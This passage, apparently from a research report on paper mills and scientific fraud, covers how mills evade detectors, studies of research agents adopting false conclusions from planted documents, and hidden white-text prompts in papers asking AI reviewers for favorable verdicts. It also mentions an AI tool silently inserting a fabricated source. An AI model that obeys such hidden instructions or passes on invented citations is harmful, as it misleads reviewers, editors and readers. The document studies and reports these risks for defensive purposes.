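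Publishers responded much more slowly than the university. By late 2025 they had retracted three of the papers, and the rest carried no notice of any kind. McIntosh and colleagues analysed 120 of the publications, which had appeared in 56 journals from 12 publishers and listed 312 authors. Other works had cited them 7,042 times, with a median of 41 citations per publication. Anyone who takes the lack of a retraction as a sign of quality would accept nearly all of them.

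In August 2026, McIntosh measured the same network's reach into patents, policy documents and clinical guidelines, using a larger set of nearly 2,000 publications. Nearly a quarter of these publications were linked to at least one research grant. Of 278 authors she traced, over 90% kept publishing after the scheme became public in 2022, and 23% were linked to a grant.

A full-text search for the network's name in January 2026 found only 140 items, so most of the nearly 2,000 publications presumably never mention it and have a looser connection, such as a shared author. Some may be sound. Patents often cite earlier work only as background, so a citation doesn't prove reliance. The 12 papers cited in clinical guidelines are the most worrying because doctors may act on those guidelines, though it is unclear how much any recommendation depended on the papers. Some of the authors who kept publishing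 may not have known what they had joined.

A retraction only warns people who see it, and papers that cited the retracted work normally stay unchanged. The Problematic Paper Screener therefore also checks reference lists. Cabanac and colleagues combine bibliographic data with retraction records, including the Retraction Watch database, to list papers that cite retracted work. The Screener also checks for references that are under an expression of concern or that its own detectors have flagged, such as papers full of tortured phrases.

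A retracted reference is only a reason to look at the citing paper. Its authors may have cited the work before the retraction, to criticise it, or for a minor point. If the main argument or the choice of experiment depends on the retracted result, the paper may need to be corrected or even retracted. A meta-analysis, which pools the numbers from many studies, may need to be recalculated without the retracted study.

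The check also depends on journals having retracted the cited papers. A paper that relied entirely on Pharmakon articles would pass unless it cited one of the three that were retracted. Checking for references that the Screener itself has flagged avoids the wait for a retraction, but a false alarm about one paper then counts against every paper that cites it.

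## How did paper mills adapt to each method of detection?

Paper mills can easily learn what publishers and sleuths look for. The Problematic Paper Screener's results are public, journals tell authors which checks they run, and editors often explain in retraction notices what exposed a paper. Investigators have described a way around almost every check. It is usually less clear whether a mill changed its methods because of a check or because better software became available.

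### From copied text to fluent text

Plagiarism software was the first method of detection, and mills evaded it with text spinners, the source of tortured phrases. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022) reports that even crude rewording got past popular paid plagiarism checkers.

Sleuths then listed the phrases, but a list only catches phrases that somebody has already noticed. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, tried to find new ones automatically. Their best method uses a language model to predict the words in a passage and flags groups of words with a low predicted probability. It found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test set, and 61% of its flags were correct, so an expert still has to check each flag.

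Language models largely removed the need for spinners. The 2022 paper, which appeared shortly before ChatGPT, found that people could spot paraphrases from online tools but had much more trouble with those from large models such as GPT-3. It predicted that anyone would soon be able to paraphrase this way with one click.

Some sellers evidently saw no need to improve. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) examined 19,969 IEEE conferences held since 2003. In 183 of them, papers with tortured phrases were more common than chance would explain. At least seven series that had run for three years or more had this problem every year. The organisers could easily have searched for the phrases before publication.

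### From one stock of pictures to new ones

The *PNAS* study also used PubPeer comments to map papers that share images. The map has 2,213 papers in 20 groups, the largest with 622 papers. These groups contain tighter clusters, and the papers in nearly every cluster came from a narrow range of years and publishers. This suggests that mills produced papers in batches from a fixed stock of images and placed each batch with a small number of publishers. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 papers.

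About 21% of these papers appeared in 2019 and another 21% in 2020, but only 6% in 2021 and 2% after that. Mills may have stopped reusing images as image-matching software spread, perhaps by switching to generated ones. But the comments run only to early 2024, and sleuths often notice a duplicate years after publication, so the delay alone could explain much of the drop.

### Detectors of AI writing

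Some journals and conferences now screen for AI writing. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS ran a commercial detector called Pangram on every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review. A mill may escape such a detector without doing anything, if the next language model writes differently enough.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) measured how quickly this happens. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba each rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors on the rewrites, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts.

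A detector trained on one model's rewrites caught nearly all of that model's other rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models tested this way. The other two models were the first of new generations. Detection fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with more than 99% for Meta's previous model. An up-to-date detector can also miss old AI text. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

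Training detectors on every model didn't solve the problem. Running all 23 detectors side by side caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight. A single detector trained on all the models together wrongly flagged fewer than 1%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The best compromise was to run the 23 detectors with a stricter joint threshold, which wrongly flagged about as few abstracts as the single detector and missed one in six of those rewrites.

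In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, so a model that evades one detector may be easy for another to catch. The test used abstracts from a single journal and a version of Pangram that has since been replaced. The more basic limitation for detecting paper mills is that the rewritten abstracts described ordinary published research, yet a perfect detector of AI writing would have flagged all of them.

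Richardson calls the contest between AI text generators and detectors "an unwinnable game altogether" in Dominy (2026), *Authorship-for-Sale*. He would rather change the incentives that make people buy papers.

### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Editors and reviewers have long used good writing as a rough sign of careful work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is one, using 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They measured the writing's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

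Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they seemed to be written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, so the short time allowed for publication is less likely to explain the result.

The study doesn't show that using AI makes research worse, since authors with weak results may rely on it more. The team also had to infer AI use from abstracts, using a detector trained on GPT-3.5's rewrites that probably missed heavily edited text. The data end in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived. Still, a paper mill can now get fluent, sophisticated English at almost no cost, and an editor who takes this as a good sign will be misled.

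### Editors who let papers in

A mill whose papers can't get past honest reviewers may look for a cooperative editor. In the *PNAS* study, researchers searched for such editors at *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor responsible for each article. The journal had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702 of them. For each of 18,329 editors, the researchers tested whether the journal had retracted more of the papers that editor accepted than expected by chance, given the retraction rate for each publication year. They adjusted for the false alarms that come from testing so many people.

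This test flagged 22 editors, and a similar one based on PubPeer comments flagged 33. The team merged the two lists, counting editors on both only once, and added editors whose own papers often went to those on the lists. This gave 45 people, or 0.25% of all editors. They had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

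The 30.2% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose most of these editors for the problems in their papers, and a journal that finds one bad paper will probably look at others from the same editor. A careless editor can also attract mills unknowingly, because authors may suggest who should handle their manuscript. But carelessness is a poor explanation for one group in the data. Between 2020 and 2023, editors from four countries sent most of their own submissions to one another, and *PLOS ONE* later retracted more than half of the papers the group had accepted. The retraction notices were nearly identical and cited concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

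In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Richardson (2025) thinks that mills have fairly open routes into some journals, whereas publishers usually say that mill papers get past their checks unnoticed. The same test picked out 53 editors at ten journals from Hindawi, the publisher that Wiley had to clean up. None of this shows when the arrangements began, so they may not have been a response to stricter reviewing.

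### Moving to another journal

Scopus and Web of Science can punish a journal by removing it from their indexes, after which its papers no longer count toward many promotions. The *PNAS* study followed an Indian broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), that responded by changing journals. ARDA's website lists the journals in which it can guarantee publication. Archived copies show that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and that 188 journals appeared on it at some point.

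Scopus later removed 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. In May 2021, ARDA took a group of removed journals off its site and replaced them with others, a practice Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping". Many papers in the listed journals are clearly off-topic, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care. In the five journals the team examined closely, between 34% and 98.7% of articles were outside the journal's stated subject.

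Scopus and Web of Science also rarely drop journals. Each removes about 100 a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

### Are mills outgrowing the response?

The team combined experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers. The annual number of these papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers, 3.6 years for papers with PubPeer comments, and 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. From these trends, the team estimates that journals will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected mill papers, and that about 10% will end up in journals removed from an index.

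The 1.5-year doubling time measures how fast the lists grew, and lists also grow when more people search. That rate also can't hold for long, because if mills wrote 2% of all papers and kept growing that fast, they would be writing every paper within ten years. Among cancer papers, the share that the *BMJ* classifier flagged rose much more slowly, from around 1% to more than 15% over about two decades, although false alarms probably hide some of the early growth.

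Richardson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of fraud on retractions from the effect of scrutiny by comparing closely related subjects within RNA biology. Journals corrected errors in 1.5% to 2.5% of papers in every subject, so readers seemed to be checking them about equally. But retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to around 4% for long noncoding RNA. This supports the view that mills favour certain subjects, though fraud sleuths also focus on certain subjects. Suspected papers are probably increasing in number faster than retractions, but the exact rate is uncertain.

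### Real data, worthless findings

Methods that look for fabricated content cannot catch a paper that contains none. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year round and records more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the results. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that this respected dataset gives a paper instant credibility without the need to fake data or manipulate images.

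*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that used the US health survey NHANES to link one factor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition. About four a year were published from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Authors in China led 2 of the 25 papers published before 2021 and 292 of the 316 published from 2021 on.

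A computer can run such an analysis for every pair of variables, and some pairs will appear linked by chance. If someone tested 700 variables that had nothing to do with depression, about 35 would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A researcher who tests many links should therefore apply a stricter threshold, but this doesn't happen when each link becomes a separate paper.

Suchak and colleagues corrected for multiple testing across 28 papers that had each linked a single factor to depression. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is no more than 0.05k / (28 × 3.93), where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/28. Only the k smallest p-values count as significant. Here k was 13, so 15 of the 28 links were no longer significant, including two with a p-value of 0.008. The correction may have been too lenient, because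 it counted only the tests that led to a paper. The 15 links aren't necessarily false, and the other 13 may still be useless, since depression has many causes and each paper concentrated on one.

The authors also used data selectively. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 used only some of the available years. Two papers linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. Trying different periods is an easy way to find one that gives a significant result.

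Some papers repeat one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counted NHANES papers that tested the same link as another paper and found 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. Three of the links were each tested in six papers.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity from rapidly scaled publications*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 36 health datasets. For nine of them, the number of papers had risen well above its earlier trend and the titles had become more formulaic. For example, 69% of the titles of papers using one US database of death records and other health statistics contained "trends" in 2025, up from 20% in 2022. The nine datasets were used in 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than the earlier trend predicted.

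The extra papers can't all be attributed to mills, because some datasets had added new material and an outsider can't easily tell a mill from many individuals who each use a chatbot to write a quick paper. Suchak and colleagues don't attribute any particular paper to a mill. Spick's team notes that tortured phrases are rare in papers of this kind, "possibly due to adaptive changes by paper mills".

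PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies that use only NHANES data without additional research (Ide and Nakayama, 2026, *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*). The *Journal of Global Health* asks authors to explain five aspects of their analysis, but *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* objects that AI can write those explanations too. Spick and colleagues want some datasets to require approval and a plan registered in advance. Approval alone may not achieve much, because three of their nine datasets already required an application, credentials or an institutional licence, and the number of papers using them at least doubled in three years.

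### Does a check last if it is expensive to pass?

Many of these cases fit the rule that a check lasts when passing it takes nearly as much work as doing the research. Paraphrasing a stolen paper, generating fluent prose and generating an image of a blot each take seconds, while the experiment might take months. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, makes the economic point that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive.

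The rule also gives reason to doubt some checks that look demanding. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools in the fight against fraudulent publishing*, describe shared data as a frontline defence because it lets other people look for inconsistencies. But *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* warns that the raw files from common laboratory devices are often editable spreadsheets or images, which are easy to fabricate. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* adds that AI trained on open data can generate realistic datasets. Asking for data makes fraud harder only if someone can connect the data to a real experiment.

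Even a check that is expensive to pass won't stop a paper mill that has a cheaper way into print. One way is to pay an editor who is willing to skip the check. A Guangzhou firm offered the editor Bernhard Sabel $2,360 per article, far less than most laboratory studies cost. Moving to a less careful journal may be cheaper still.

NHANES papers are a harder case. A mill that uses the survey has to do the analysis, so passing a check for real data takes as much work as doing the research. By the rule, this check should last, and it probably will, but it doesn't help because the research itself takes little work and is worthless. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) proposes practical steps to help journals and readers recognise such papers, which means judging a study's value rather than its authenticity.

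Some checks that are easy to run have kept working longer than the rule predicts. IOP Publishing was still retracting papers for tortured phrases in October 2026, more than five years after the first list. This is partly because a mill can't rewrite a paper once it is in print, so a new check works on everything already published. Mills also have little reason to avoid a check that conferences don't run. Searching for mills' adverts still works for a different reason. A mill could easily stop posting titles in public, but it would lose customers.

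The rule may also be stricter than necessary. The five authorship slots on a typical paper sell for about $3,000 in total, so a check that costs more than that to pass would ruin many mills, even if the real study would have cost ten times as much. But mills with richer customers could raise their prices to cover the cost.

Whether fraud is profitable depends on how often it is punished as well as how much it costs. *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* simulates scientists who compete for funding, some of them dishonest. In the model, detection has to catch about 77% of fraud before the dishonest group's share of funding starts to shrink. That threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but it is far above the quarter of suspected mill papers that journals are likely to retract.

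### Adaptation or replacement?

Fraud may improve because the same people learn from being caught, or because better mills replace worse ones. Two cases are clear evidence of learning. ARDA's website shows its list of journals before and after Scopus acted, and a Russian mill planted thousands of fake contracts once it noticed researchers collecting its offers.

There is no comparable evidence for text and images, where investigators mostly see changes in the literature as a whole. The NHANES papers contain few tortured phrases, but their producers may never have used a spinner. The surge in these papers began in 2022, before chatbots were widely available, and free software for analysing the survey may have helped to start it. It could well have happened even if nobody had compiled a list of tortured phrases. Sleuths also catch careless mills more easily than careful ones, so the papers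 they find make mills look slower to improve than they are.

If known mills adapt, publishers have reason to keep watching them after a mass retraction, and ARDA's list shows which journals to examine next. If new mills replace the old ones, banning the people behind the last scandal will do little to stop the next, because the new sellers won't be among those banned.

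## What happens when a research agent reads fabricated papers?

A developer may train a model on a fabricated paper along with millions of genuine ones. An agent may also find the paper later while searching for sources. And some papers contain hidden text that instructs any AI system reading them to give a favorable verdict. Solving one of these problems often leaves the others unsolved. A search tool can drop a retracted paper from its results immediately, but a model trained on that paper keeps whatever it learned. An agent that ignores every hidden instruction can still rely on a false result.

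Outside a laboratory, it is often hard to tell how a false claim got into an AI system's answer. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at Gothenburg University, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot later presented the disease as real. Chatbots can search the web, so these answers may have come from training, a search or both.

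### One false document in the search results

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled what the agents could find. They took 100 research questions from a public test set and invented a specific false conclusion for each. One question asked how to simulate an electric field acting on a catalyst when nobody knows which way its molecules point. The researchers made up a new setting in the chemistry program Gaussian, and their false conclusion was that it solved the problem, improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and was already used by 92% of research groups in the field.

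A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, then wrote documents supporting each false conclusion. They were styled as research papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and the team varied the standing of the institution named as the source. Five models with web access checked every document, and the team kept only the 5,933 that all five judged false. People also checked each of the 100 conclusions against authoritative sources.

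The team added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent with three different language models. The documents contained no instructions to the agent. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or disputed it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports, and its scores matched those of human judges on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

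None of the reports reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was planted. This shows that the documents caused the errors, though the 0% baseline is unsurprising because an agent would be unlikely to invent the same nonexistent Gaussian setting by itself. Planting more documents made little difference. The average peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five.

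The position of the false documents in a list of results also hardly mattered, but when the agent saw them mattered much more. When up to three false documents appeared in the agent's first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion. When the same number appeared at the end of its last search, just before it wrote the report, 85.5% did. An agent that sees a false claim early runs more searches, and what it finds may displace the claim before it writes the report.

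The fabricated documents were most persuasive when they looked like research papers. With other conditions equal, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when its source was a paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. The prestige of the source's institution had a smaller effect, with adoption rates of 61.0% for the most prestigious and 46.2% for the least. Paper mills sell documents in this research-paper format, usually with a real journal's name attached.

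Some of the agents' apparent resistance to false conclusions came from failing to find the planted documents. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker adopted 55% of the false conclusions and DeerFlow adopted 76%. But WebThinker retrieved a planted document in only 72% of its tasks, compared with 94% for DeerFlow. When a planted document was in the results, the six combinations of agent and model adopted its conclusion between 51% and 81% of the time.

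All three models were also among the five that had checked the documents. When asked to verify the planted documents, each model correctly judged every one to be false, but then accepted many of the same claims while doing research. The models could therefore catch the errors but often didn't check for them.

The only commercial system in the test, Google's Gemini Deep Research, adopted 27% of the false conclusions when given one document and 54% when given three. It adopted only 8% when the three documents came from low-prestige sources. These rates aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the team couldn't alter Google's search results and had to supply the documents as local files. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had the highest general capability score of the three models used with the open-source agents, but also the highest failure rate in WebThinker. Three models are too few to show how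 capability affects failure rates, and newer models may do better.

### Telling the agent to check

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. Without them, it adopted between 60% and 76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model. The first defence added an instruction to every question to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or several independent ones supported it. This lowered the range to between 37% and 57%. The second used another agent to check the finished report claim by claim and correct or remove what it could not confirm. With this defence, the range was 20% to 58%.

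Using both defences worked best for two of the models, and the lowest rate was 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, however, the rate with both was 62%, slightly worse than with either defence alone. A likely reason is that the second agent searched the same sources as the first, including the planted documents, so it could find the false claim again and take this as confirmation.

The same thing could easily happen with mill papers. Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske studied a molecule called SNHG1. An agent that looks for independent support for a claim about SNHG1 will find plenty of supporting papers from apparently unrelated teams, but Zielske thought most of those papers looked fake.

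### How closely do the planted documents resemble mill papers?

The team wrote each planted document to answer one particular question and filled it with terms that a search would match, so the 54.7% figure does not estimate how often a mill paper misleads an agent. A typical mill paper reports that an obscure molecule affects one kind of cancer cell. An agent answering a broad question about cancer may never retrieve that paper, or may mention it only briefly.

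The planted documents were also easier to deal with than mill papers, because the team kept only those that five models could recognise as false by searching the web. A reader can check Gaussian's documentation to see whether a setting exists, but no search can establish whether somebody ran the experiment described in a mill paper. Cackowski and Zielske had to do a series of experiments of their own. Defences that rely on searching would probably work less well on mill papers.

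The finding that extra documents made little difference is also hard to apply to a field full of mill papers. All the documents planted for a question supported the same conclusion, so the agent could make only one mistake. Mill papers on one molecule make many different claims, and an agent could repeat each of them. On the other hand, a single planted document may have been so effective because no genuine source discussed the invented claim, so nothing contradicted it. Claims about obscure molecules often go uncontradicted too, since few honest laboratories have reason to test them.

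### Retracted papers without the warning

Retracted papers allow a more realistic test, because they are real publications and a careful reader could find out that something is wrong with them. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025, using 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted.

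Each tool was asked for an overview of each article's topic and a list of relevant articles, then to summarize the article itself and say whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Claude did so for 7, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for 6 each, Perplexity for 5 and Microsoft Copilot for 4. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, the three tools designed for research, did not answer all five correctly for any article.

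This is a strict standard, since one wrong answer in five counted as a failure and "heavily criticized" did not count as a warning. The topic overviews are closer to what a research agent does. SciSpace included 8 of the 15 articles in its overviews without a warning, and Claude, Perplexity, ScienceOS and Consensus each included 6. Copilot included only 2, but the test can't show whether it recognised the others as retracted or didn't find them. Answers also varied between attempts. When the team repeated its questions, Consensus switched between right and wrong on about one in four.

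These were free versions of tools that have since changed, and 15 articles are too few to rank them. The sample was also easier than a sample of mill papers would be. It included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism, whose retraction has been in the news for years, while retractions of mill papers get almost no coverage.

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay compared a famous retraction with an obscure one. RAG systems retrieve documents and have a language model write an answer from them. The famous paper was a 2020 study of mentoring in science. Of the six specialised academic assistants he tried, Elicit and Ai2 Scholar QA mentioned its retraction, while Scite, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised the paper without mentioning it. The general "deep research" modes of OpenAI, Gemini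 and Perplexity, which search the whole web, also mentioned the retraction.

For the second test, Tay chose another 2020 paper, which its journal had retracted in June 2021 after a reader noticed errors in the analysis. Only a Retraction Watch post and a brief PubPeer comment had discussed it. Ai2 Scholar QA gave no warning this time, probably because its earlier warning had relied on articles that criticised the famous paper, and no articles had mentioned this one. Primo failed again. OpenAI and Gemini found the Retraction Watch post and passed. Elicit, SciSpace and Scite hardly ever retrieved the paper, possibly because some tools rank retracted work lower.

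Undermind failed the first test and passed the second because, in its reference lists, only the obscure paper's title included "RETRACTED"; the famous paper's didn't. An assistant may thus miss a retraction because its database lacks the information. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect the same of the research tools they tested, several of which rely on their own collections and don't regularly update them from sources such as PubMed. A copy that a tool stored before the retraction won't be marked as retracted.

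An AI tool can fail to warn users about a retraction even when its database records it correctly. Scite's ordinary search marked the famous paper as retracted, but its AI assistant dropped the label somewhere between finding the record and writing the answer, and summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction.

Uploaded files are another gap, because a PDF downloaded before a retraction will never show it. Tay uploaded an unmarked copy of the obscure paper to several systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Elicit and Google's NotebookLM. None warned him, even when he uploaded a version with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. NotebookLM often missed the stamp unless he asked directly whether the paper had been retracted.

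All of these faults look fixable, but fixing them would help only with retracted papers. A tool with perfect retraction data would still miss nearly all papers from the Pharmakon authorship scheme.

### Training on papers marked as false

A trained model doesn't store papers as separate records that a developer can delete. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore think it more realistic to check a model's answers for retracted work than to remove that work from the model. A model could also learn that a paper is unreliable if its training data include the retraction notice.

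Experiments that Owain Evans and colleagues published in May 2026 give some reason to doubt this. They trained language models on documents that stated a claim and warned that it was false, and the models came to treat the claim as true anyway, an effect known as negation neglect.

The wording of the warning may matter. In informal follow-up training experiments, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that a flat denial, such as "The document below is false", had little effect. Belief in the false claims fell significantly when a warning of about the same length instead attributed the document to a well-known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who said it was false. gabeorosan guesses that models learn more easily from warnings that resemble those in the ordinary text they have already been trained on. These are early results from one person's project.

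Most retraction notices are closer to the flat denial. A journal typically adds "RETRACTED" to the title and publishes a short statement, often on a separate page, but leaves the original text unchanged. Training data may contain the paper without the statement, particularly if the developer collected the paper before the retraction or from another website. Even if the data contain both, the paper still describes its result over several pages, while the notice may cover only other matters, such as authorship or peer review.

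Journals have a good reason to be vague, since they often know that nobody should rely on a mill paper's result but not whether the result is false. When somebody has shown what is wrong with a paper, explaining the problem in the notice may help. For instance, a notice describing the identical graphs Zielske found would resemble the expert's warning in gabeorosan's experiments, though nobody has tested whether a model would learn more from it. These experiments are better evidence about warnings than about how much harm a single paper does, because deliberately training a model on a false claim differs from including one retracted paper among millions of documents.

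### Hidden messages to AI reviewers

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that more than a dozen preprints, mostly in computer science, contained hidden requests for AI tools to review them favorably. The requests were in white or tiny lettering so that people would not see them, according to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a language model has to read, in the hope that it will follow them instead of its user's. Some of those responsible defended the practice. Hidden text can also serve as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI, but the researcher Zhicheng Lin argued that a trap doesn't need to ask for praise, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

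Such text has since appeared in a journal. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* in November 2026 for breaching its editorial policies. The authors confirmed that they had added a hidden instruction to the data availability statement of a revised manuscript, in white one-point type.

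The instruction is fairly easy to find because software has to be able to read it. According to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026), the sleuth Nick Brown, who helped devise the GRIM check on averages, found one in a different preprint by searching Google Scholar for typical wording and then searching the PDF. It was in a figure, in tiny letters the same color as the graph. Like searches for tortured phrases, this method finds only wording that somebody has thought to look for.

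Instructions hidden in a paper can sway AI reviewers, at least in simulations. Tomorrow's Publisher describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that added hidden instructions to papers in simulated medical peer review. All three AI systems tested gave those papers higher quality scores, and in some conditions they went from recommending none of the papers for acceptance to recommending nearly all of them. The systems also became worse at finding scientific flaws. Giving them stricter reviewing instructions didn't consistently prevent these effects. Nobody knows how often a hidden instruction has changed the outcome of a real review.

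The machine-learning conference ICML declared in 2025 that hiding a prompt in a paper to obtain a favorable review is scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models. ICML compared this to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Guidelines in South Korea now ban hidden prompts too, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

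Conferences have also acted against reviewers who misuse language models. ICML requires some authors to review other people's submissions, and in 2026 it found that 398 of these reviewers had broken its rules on language models. It rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). That year NeurIPS, another AI conference, put its own hidden instructions into the papers it sent out for review. They tell a language model to include certain phrases, which would expose a reviewer who had pasted in the paper. Some scientists objected on social media, The Transmitter reports. In its 2025 statement, ICML had explicitly allowed hidden prompts meant to catch such reviewers.

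An author who hides a prompt in a paper is usually counting on a reviewer to break the rules by using AI. But some venues now provide AI reviews themselves. The AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review one openly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. More venues may do the same. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

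A hidden message that stays in the published file can also reach any research agent that reads the paper. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents would protect the agent from such messages, but not from fabricated results. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left instructions out of their planted documents, and the agents still adopted most of the false conclusions.

### Are human readers more careful?

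Zhu and colleagues didn't give the same questions and documents to people, so their experiment can't show whether a human researcher would have done better. But people do keep citing papers after they are retracted. Retraction Watch mentions a study that found that "black marks" on published papers don't change how often other researchers cite them. Many journal pages have a small button that shows whether an article has been corrected or retracted, but Tay points out that most readers never click it.

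Specialists have one advantage in that they may be studying the same thing in their own laboratory, as Cackowski was. An agent that only reads has no comparable advantage, and neither does a person reading outside their field.

Human mistakes are also getting harder to separate from AI ones. The medical journal *Cureus* published a paper that cited the bixonimania preprints as genuine research, and the journal's reviewers didn't notice. *Cureus* retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. According to the newsletter aicentral, Osmanovic Thunström thinks researchers are using AI tools to collect citations without reading the cited works.

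## What unsound material do AI systems add when they write papers?

An author who lets an AI tool collect citations and never opens the cited works can publish fabricated references, which name works that do not exist, or unsupported citations, which name real works that do not back up the claim. An AI system that also does the research can report a result it never obtained. Even if its data, references and results are all real, it may mass-produce trivial papers, like the formulaic studies of NHANES health survey data.

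Some of these faults are much harder to find than others. A reader can look up a cited title in seconds to check that the paper exists, but has to read the paper to learn whether it supports a claim, and may have to repeat an experiment to learn whether a result is real. None of these checks shows whether a paper is trivial.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. Fortune (2026) reports that Topaz, who leads a Columbia University team developing AI for healthcare, found that an AI tool had added a fabricated source to his own work without telling him. He wondered how people without his expertise were faring. A paper mill that uses AI to generate its reference lists will publish the same kind of reference, although it does mean to deceive. A fabricated reference therefore shows that nobody checked the source, but not why, or whether the paper's own findings are false.

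### Counting references that do not exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest count so far, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint sites arXiv (mainly physics and computing), bioRxiv (mainly biology) and SSRN (mainly social science), and from a 10% sample of the journal articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

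The team's program searched for each title in two large databases and accepted near matches, such as titles that differed by no more than three characters. A language model then set aside references to news articles and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. The team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that remained unmatched.

Many of the references that were still missing were probably real works in obscure or foreign-language journals. The team compared each month's share of missing references with the share in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and attributed the increase to language models. They adjusted for changes in which journals and conferences authors were citing, but didn't try to judge individual references.

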